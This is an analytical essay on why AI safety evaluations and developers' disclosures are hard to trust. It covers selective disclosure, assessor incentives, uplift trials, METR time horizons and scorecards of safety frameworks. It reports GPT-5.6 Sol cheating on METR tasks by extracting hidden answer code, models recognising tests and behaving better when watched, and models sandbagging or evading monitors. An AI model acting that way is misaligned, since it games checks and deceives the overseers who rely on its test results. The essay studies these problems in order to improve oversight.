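Some invented numbers show how much these problems could matter. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous. A good test catches 80 of them, and it also raises false alarms on 5% of the 900 safe models, which is 45. That leaves 20 dangerous models and 855 safe ones with a pass. The chance that a model with a pass is dangerous is 20/875, or about 2.3%. In general, if the test catches a fraction d of dangerous models, the chance is

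0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.95]

| How the developer tests | Dangerous models that pass (of 100) | Safe models that pass (of 900) | Chance that a model with a pass is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation, catches 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Weak elicitation, catches 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Catches 80%, but the developer tries up to three times and reports a pass | 48.8 | 899.9 | 5.1% |
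| Passes everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |

With weak elicitation, two and a half times as many dangerous models pass. An outsider would struggle to notice, because the share of all models that pass rises only from 87.5% to 90.5%. If a test passes every model, a model that passes is as likely to be dangerous as it was before the test, 10%, so the pass provides no evidence of safety.

The third row assumes the tries are independent. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each time, so its chance of passing at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. Each test is as good as the one in the first row, but repeating it after a failure and not after a pass makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. A team could do this in good faith if it believed the first result was a glitch.

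A developer might choose a weaker test even if it published everything and customers knew how good the test was. Suppose customers will accept a model if the chance that it is dangerous after passing is no more than 5%, and a test that catches 55% of dangerous models just meets that limit. A developer that could catch 80% with the same rate of false alarms would gain nothing commercially from the extra effort, and it would have to hold back more of its models. Customers would then get the weakest test they are willing to accept.

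### Why silence is hard to interpret

The market might solve the problem of hidden results. If customers assumed the worst about any company that withheld its results, companies would have a reason to publish them. Two economists worked out this argument in 1981.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, they infer that the box is empty. So a seller with any apples does best to state the exact number. Economists call this process unravelling. The seller with the fullest box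 discloses the number, which makes buyers think less of the sellers who haven't, which gives the next-best seller a reason to disclose, and so on.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of his data on a product but can't misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best response is to reveal everything. By this logic, if a developer published all its results except those on biology, customers would assume the biology results were very bad.

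The argument depends on buyers being able to tell that the seller is withholding something. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers are reluctant to disclose facts about their firms even when disclosure would not change future earnings. In his model, only some managers have the information and outsiders can't tell which ones, so a manager who discloses nothing may not have the information.

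Grossman's apples show what follows. Suppose that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely and that half of the sellers have never counted. A seller who hasn't counted can't give a number. Let t be the number of apples that buyers expect from a silent seller. Sellers who have counted fewer than t will stay silent too, so the silent group contains all those who never counted, whose boxes average 50 apples, and those who counted fewer than t, whose boxes average t/2. For buyers' expectations to be right, t must equal the average of the whole group:

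t = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (t/100)]

Solving for t gives about 41. A seller who counts 60 apples reports the number, while one who counts five stays silent and gets the price of a 41-apple box. Even when buyers know that 90% of sellers have counted, t falls only to 24, so roughly the worst quarter of results stay hidden.

Outsiders often don't know whether an AI developer ran a particular test, on which version of the model, or with how much effort. If a system card omits a result, the company may have skipped the test, found the result inconclusive or been alarmed by it. In theory, the results companies hide will be the worst ones, which matter most for safety. A possible remedy is to require the test, or at least a public list of every test the company ran, so that outsiders could learn something from a missing result.

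Buyers' scepticism also does little to protect people outside the sale. Someone who buys an empty box of apples bears the loss, but a buyer may want an AI model that is very good at hacking, and the victims of the hacking have no part in the sale. Safety is also harder to verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a developer's claim that its model is safe is more like the doctor's. Grossman suggests warranties for cases where quality is hard to verify but breakdowns are easy to see, since a seller who won't cover breakdowns looks suspicious. Warranties would work for ordinary AI failures, but no company could cover the losses from a pandemic.

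### When the company picks and pays its assessor

Hiring an outsider doesn't fully solve these problems, because a company that chooses its assessor can also, to some extent, choose the result. The third row of the table applies equally to a developer that goes to three assessors in turn and publishes only the report that clears its model, even if all three assessors are honest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around, as well as disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

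Payment raises a similar problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to upset the client. Researchers have measured how much this incentive distorts findings in other industries.

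Economic models suggest that the design of tests changes when sellers are the ones buying them. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. In *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), an owner can buy a test and then hide the score, so buyers who see no score can't tell whether the result was bad or the owner never bought the test, which is the problem Dye described. *Certification Design with Common Values* finds that the test design that suits the certifier leaves some sellers untested and reveals only part of the information. A regulator that wanted transparency would prefer a less precise test, because more sellers would take it and publish the result. These models concern goods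 with a market price and don't show how large the effects would be in AI, but they give reason to doubt that the most sophisticated assessment is always the most useful one for the public.

Outside assessors have interests of their own. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products. They wrote it for Forum AI, which is building the kind of independent evaluation they say is needed. Their evidence so far comes from rating how AI models report the news, so it is of little use for judging risks from weapons or hacking. Forum AI also sensibly keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train for them, but readers must then take part of the work on trust, just as they do with a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce,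 three organizations that could expect more work if audits became normal. An assessor whose donors worry about AI may even benefit from an alarming result. These interests don't refute the assessors' arguments, but they are a good reason for readers to ask assessors the same questions about money and unpublished results that they ask developers.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

If companies hold most of the evidence, governments have to decide how much of it to wait for before they act. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because a major law based on a poor understanding of them could do more harm than good.

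They also called for more evidence, through research on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines, and through monitoring of harm after release. They suggested that a registry of capable models might help. Their most useful proposal was probably a blueprint setting out in advance which policies should follow if a certain ability or harm appeared, because people who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on how to respond to it.

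Casper and colleagues replied that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose and employ or fund many of the researchers. It is also a poor guide to unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the arithmetic for clean test results. Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation.

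Casper and colleagues' solution depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce process rules, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

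The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues set their high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy, and a duty to register a model hardly qualifies. The main weakness of their proposal is that it doesn't say who would have to produce the evidence. If only companies can supply it, a high standard gives them something close to a veto over regulation. The standard also applies to the decision to regulate but not to the decision to release, so a lack of evidence favours release. Requiring a safety case would make a lack of evidence a reason to delay release.

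Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco shows that people have abused demands for evidence before, but not that anyone is doing so here. They complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had company ties that the article did not list. This is a fair criticism of the disclosure, but it does not answer the article's argument. *Smokescreen*, which also draws the tobacco parallel, acknowledges that some AI industry leaders publicise the risks of their own technology. It offers the cynical explanation that they want to look like the only people who can solve the problem. That may be true of some of them, but the theory is hard to test because it treats both silence and candour as signs of self-interest.

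Process rules also impose burdens. Casper and colleagues call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. That seems right for registration, but not for an independent assessment of every frontier model, which takes time and scarce experts. A badly designed rule could even backfire. If the law made companies publish every result but didn't make them run any tests, the easiest way to avoid a bad result would be to test less. The 15 goals avoid this problem because they include a duty to carry out risk assessments as well as report them.

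*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published after the veto, drew on both positions. It noted that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so it counted careful analysis and the history of other technologies as evidence, and it recommended policies that would produce more evidence. This approach is sensible for a young field, although a broader definition of evidence also admits weaker arguments.

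On balance, Casper and colleagues have the better argument about process rules, and Bommasani and colleagues are right to want more proof before costly restrictions. But even a duty to test and publish would leave the developer in charge of elicitation. A company could comply by using a test that catches 50% of dangerous models, and its published pass would look the same as one from a test that catches 80%. To tell them apart, readers would need to know how many hours the testers spent, which tools and model versions they used, and how many attempts they made.

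## Experiments on what safety tests detect and what they miss

Hours, tools and attempts can change a test's result, and several experiments give an idea of how much. Some suggest that tests make models look weaker than they are, while others suggest that a good score exaggerates how useful a model would be outside the test.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption behind OpenAI's virology threshold, that a model which outperforms experts on written tests would also help a beginner in a laboratory.

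Their uplift trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on tasks that imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to pick.

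The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and practised forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. Leading models at the time scored higher than experts on written biology tests, so those tests were a poor guide to what a beginner could do with the models' help.

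One possible reason, based on the participants' chat logs, is that the models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. An expert might have caught these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

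The trial doesn't show that the models were safe, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half.

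The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, though these steps are not independent, because nobody reaches a late step without passing the early ones. A modest benefit seems likely, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result of the analysis they had planned.

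The trial doesn't show that the models were dangerous either. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. But an average over students is an imperfect measure of danger. A terrorist group needs only one member who succeeds, and no trial of 153 people could detect a rise in someone's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

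The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body, helped fund the trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. Staff of several developers also helped. This is a conflict of interest, because the Forum's members benefit from a finding of little uplift. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group they came from, so a funder had little opportunity to influence the main result.

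No randomised laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The best public evidence on this question therefore concerns models more than a year old, and developers have released several generations since.

### Ten attempts at a network

Small numbers cause the same trouble when the test subject is a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has models attack a simulated network, and has reported three successes in ten attempts in one case and six in ten in another. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the underlying success rates are 30% and 60%.

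The usual way to find the range of plausible rates is to look for the lowest and highest ones that could reasonably have produced the result. For three successes in ten, they are the values of p at which

P(3 or more successes in 10) = 0.025, so p ≈ 7%

P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = 0.025, so p ≈ 65%

| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
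| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

The first two intervals overlap a great deal. If the true rate were 45% in both cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60% would require about 40 attempts in each case.

The width of the interval doesn't matter for some decisions. Three successes prove that the model can complete the attack, and even at a 7% success rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would have about an even chance of getting in at least once. The width matters much more when a developer says that a new version is no more dangerous than the last, or that a safeguard has halved the success rate. It also matters when every attempt fails, because after ten failures in ten attempts the true rate could still be as high as 26%, by the formula for clean runs.

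### What effort does to a score

More attempts narrow the interval, but they can't correct a score that is too low because the testers used poor prompts or stopped too early. To correct that, testers have to vary the effort and see how the score changes.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. It then calculated the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.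 A model achieves more than a person below that budget and less above it. Correct measurements could therefore lead a tester who stopped at $1,000 to conclude that the best models beat people at this work, and one who went on to $10,000 to conclude the opposite.

Extra effort doesn't always raise a score. When METR ran models inside Codex and Claude Code, the developers' own coding tools, it found no significant difference from its simpler software. In the laboratory trial, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The work depended on judging things by eye, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The group had received four hours of training in using AI. A skilled user might have got much more out of the same models, so an uplift trial with beginners and a red-teaming exercise with experts can give very different results for one model, and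 both can be correct.

A finding that a model has not reached a threshold is sound only if the testers have grounds to believe that nobody will improve on their result by enough to cross it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is the ability to do tasks that take a person 40 hours, and that testers measure 15 hours. If better prompts and tools would double that figure, the model is still below the threshold at 30 hours, but if they would triple it, the model is above the threshold at 45. The testers therefore need grounds to believe that nobody will improve on their result by a factor of more than about 2.7. They have to argue for this separately, because they can't tell from the score how much higher it could have gone. The argument also has to hold for as long as the model is in use, while outsiders keep finding better ways to use it.

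### One model, three answers

Scoring can change a test's result even more than effort can. The clearest example comes from METR's time horizons, probably the best-known measurements of what AI systems can do on their own.

METR collects software tasks and pays programmers to do them, to see how long they take. One task, according to Understanding AI, was to speed up a tool for testing financial trades, which took people about eight hours. METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a task takes a person:

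P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In December 2025 METR estimated h for Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For 80% success, the length dropped to 27 minutes. With these two figures, the formula gives a k of about 0.58, and the same curve would put the horizon for 99% success at about seven seconds.

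The seven-second figure is unreliable because the curve has no data at that point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But the calculation shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the horizon therefore reveals nothing about reliability. He is right when it comes to trusting a model with important work. But 50% may be enough for an attacker who can discard failed attempts, so the lower bar is better for assessing misuse.

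In June 2026 the method ran into cheating, a problem that changing the success rate could not fix. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon before its release and caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard practice of counting cheating as failure gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

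The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. Recent estimates have horizons doubling about every four months, so a factor of 24 represents about a year and a half of progress. None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats may also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model never did. But in a test of how dangerous a model is at hacking, breaking into the scoring system arguably demonstrates the skill being tested.

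METR did not consider any of the values robust. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This seems reasonable for a threshold that was probably a long way off. But some of the evidence came from the developer, and the rest depended on Sol having followed the trend, which is one of the things a dangerous-capability test is supposed to check.

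### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

The human side of the comparison is uncertain too. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

METR treats the time a task takes a person as exactly known, although it sometimes has only a few attempts to go on, or none that succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, carried this uncertainty through the calculation. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The author is pseudonymous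 and AI wrote nearly all the code, so the exact figures need checking, but the pattern makes sense because an error that shifts every model's horizon equally doesn't change the trend. This is a problem for safety testing because thresholds are set at fixed levels, and METR's method measures levels less reliably than trends.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the method because the tasks are unrealistic and the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. Both complaints have some force. METR agrees with the first and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. But Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. A biased sample of programmers can distort the number of hours, but it doesn't explain why newer models finish tasks that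 older ones failed.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". There are at least two reasons for this. First, a test measures a model's limit only if it includes tasks on which the model fails, and those tasks are now so long that having people complete them for comparison is slow and expensive. For some of the new tasks, METR estimated how long people would need. Second, the capabilities increasingly involve judgement, which a computer can't score.

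METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. On the same kind of task, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A few experts' ratings of a few designs can't be as precise as a time horizon measured in hours, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

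Records of real work offer another check. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. The improvement was fast, but these rates are well below what a horizon of 11 hours or more would suggest. Success varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

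In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long. The gap is real but probably smaller than that, because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist working in a familiar field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's researchers are that much faster, a factor of about three remains unexplained. Naam also inferred the benchmark-based estimate from a broader index of ability instead of using a direct measurement.

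Even a correct estimate of average performance at work would be a poor measure of danger. The average includes tasks that OpenAI's agents do badly but that the research requires, whereas somebody who wants to misuse a model can choose the tasks it is good at.

### When a model recognises the test

Most of the errors so far would occur even if the model always behaved the same way. But a model with evaluation awareness can recognise when it is being tested and may behave differently, which matters most for tests of behaviour.

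In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model showed it recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to act deceptively in it. An increase during training is more worrying than a high figure for one model, because it suggests that developers can produce evaluation awareness without trying to.

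Test recognition becomes a serious problem when it is frequent. Suppose a model recognises the test in a fraction a of runs and always behaves well in those runs. They give no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so n clean runs count as only n(1 − a). At 20.6%, 300 clean runs count as about 238, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.3%. At 95%, they count as 15, and the limit is about 18%. The true value of a may be higher than the measured one, since a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Recognition could also make a model fail more often in tests than elsewhere, if it breaks a rule because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

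The 2026 evidence suggests that the problem persists. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. METR gave no rate, so it is unclear whether Sol's was above or below the previous year's 20.6%. Other experiments have shown that some models can deliberately underperform on tests or evade the systems that monitor them.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's frequent and fairly open misbehaviour, because this meant OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR said it could become *more* concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is sound, but it means that no result on a behaviour test would be good news by itself. A developer would also need evidence about why the model behaved well, such as a record of what it was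 trained on or an examination of its internal activity.

### Which limits come from the developer

Much of the evidence here points to problems that would remain even if somebody with no stake in the result ran the same test with the same access. METR has no model to sell, and Sol's cheating still left it with three incompatible answers. A test limited to ten attempts has the same limitation whoever runs it, and a model that can recognise OpenAI's tests may recognise a government's as well. Money for more runs, longer trials and better tasks might help with these problems.

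The developer's own interests can affect the results through the choices a tester has to make, such as when to stop improving the prompts, how to count cheating and which figures to publish. METR published all three values for Sol. A developer could have published only the 11.3 hours and truthfully said that it had followed METR's standard method. Readers would have had no reason to suspect that another defensible method gave a figure 24 times as high.

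Developers can also limit what an outsider reports. OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about Sol's risk that depended on non-public information, although METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

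Outsiders can't answer some questions without the developer's help. METR says that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

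## Reviews of what developers publish and promise

Most outsiders never see a developer's internal systems, so several groups have scored the documents it chooses to publish, such as its safety framework and system cards, against lists of criteria. The scores measure disclosure and stated policy, not safety. A company may score well on promises it later breaks, while one that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly.

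### How reviewers score a document

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for partial coverage with few details, 50% for decent coverage with important gaps, and 100% only for exemplary coverage. A commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". The researchers ignored system cards because a card records what a company did with one model, while a framework is a commitment about future ones.

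In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 15 companies that made the 2023 pledges, and Apple, which joined in 2024, had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had used outside red-teamers, and gave a point only if the company itself had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6% of them, about halfway between the 50% expected from coin flips and full agreement. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement, which the whole team then discussed and settled.

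The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgement. For its AI Safety Index, it collects public documents and companies' answers to a survey. A panel of AI and governance experts then grades each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averages the panel's grades. It doesn't publish each reviewer's grades, so readers can't tell whether one harsh reviewer pulled down an average.

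The institute also campaigns on AI risk. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Its 2026 index has 37 indicators. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. On these two indicators, a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or ignoring it.

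### What the scores show

| Company | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, summer 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | D | D+ | 67% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 20% | C− | C | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – | 67% |
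| xAI | 16% | D | F | – |
| Nvidia | 16% | – | – | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – | 43% |

Anthropic gets 80% in one column and 34% in another because the reviewers set very different standards. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. Neither percentage measures how safe Anthropic is. The order of the companies is more informative, and OpenAI and Anthropic lead in every column.

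Even the ranking depends on what reviewers count. The framework score is an unweighted average of four parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Without governance, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, by 33% to 29%, and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, falls from third to fifth. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework. Readers would want to know about such a tie if a developer had it, though it doesn't show that the score is biased.

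The median framework scored 18%. The sixteen companies in the White House study averaged 53%, from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which doesn't match its own company scores.) A company may have scored zero only because it kept its security arrangements private, which can be sensible. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks.

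The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded seven companies, and the best grade was Anthropic's C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities that could enable large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. One reviewer complained that companies usually did not explain how a test related to the risk it was meant to measure. SaferAI supplied the index's analysis of safety frameworks, so this edition is not independent of the framework study.

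The best grade has not changed since. In December 2025 the institute graded eight companies, five of which had answered its survey, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026 it graded nine and failed three: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.66 between the summers of 2025 and 2026, on a scale where an A is 4, while its models improved far more.

### What the companies leave out

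The frameworks often score lowest on arrangements that would let somebody challenge a decision to release a model. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it was unclear whether the officer was supposed to make the decisions or challenge them. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit (checks by staff who are independent of the people managing the risk). Amazon and Meta surely have financial auditors, but their frameworks give auditors no role in AI risk.

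None of the twelve companies set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. All of them also scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside assessors' reports, so the redactions in METR's work at Anthropic did not break any promise in these documents.

To see how much better companies could do, Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion:

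ceiling = Σᵢ wᵢ × maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢⱼ is company j's score on it. The result was 54%, three times the median, and for governance alone it was 75%. This is a good argument against any company that calls a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. Both figures are probably a little too high, though, because scoring involves judgement and taking the best of twelve scores tends to pick out the most generous ones. It is also easier for a company to make a commitment when its models are too weak to trigger it.

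Companies also leave gaps in their test results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examines whether developers tested models both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows how much harm a model could do if somebody stole it or got past its refusals, while testing with them shows how hard it is to get past the refusals. A model that refuses nearly every dangerous request may be harmless even without safeguards, or it may be very dangerous and help a terrorist after a single jailbreak, and only a test without safeguards can distinguish these cases.

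The researchers work for FAR.AI, a research organisation that also tests models for OpenAI. Among the 2024 models they reviewed, only OpenAI's o1 had detailed results from tests both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported tests of a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't say how often that version refused, and it reported no tests with safeguards. Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards but none without them. Meta published one sentence saying it had found no meaningful help to malicious users from Llama 3.1. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its V3 model.

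*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which FAR.AI tested four models on chemistry questions related to weapons, then turned the questions into requests that an attacker might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. The first result alone would have made the two models look equally risky. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used harmless-looking questions instead, which may understate what the models could do.

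Some companies have improved their practices since the 2025 review, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show, so the review does not describe the whole industry today.

### What companies disclosed about outside testing

The December 2025 edition of the index also compared what companies had disclosed about outside tests of their leading models before release. The Future of Life Institute found the following:

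| Model | Assessors the company named | Longest access | Least restricted version | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not stated | Early version, restrictions not stated | After company review |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine, including METR and SecureBio | 2–3 weeks | No filters or refusal training | Pre-release work only after company review |
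| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | None | 3–5 weeks | Filters switched off | Google DeepMind's staff wrote the reports |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | None | Over 5 weeks | No filters or refusal training | After company review |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | A Chinese state research academy | Not stated | No filters or refusal training | Free after release |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for the leading models of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

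xAI reported giving its assessors more time than OpenAI did, and said they finished before the model went into broad use inside the company, whereas OpenAI's finished after that point. But xAI's claims come from its own survey answers, and nobody can confirm them with the assessors, because xAI did not name them. OpenAI named its assessors, and METR published a full report. A review that counted only weeks of access would favour xAI, even though its claims are harder to check.

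### Promises with conditions attached

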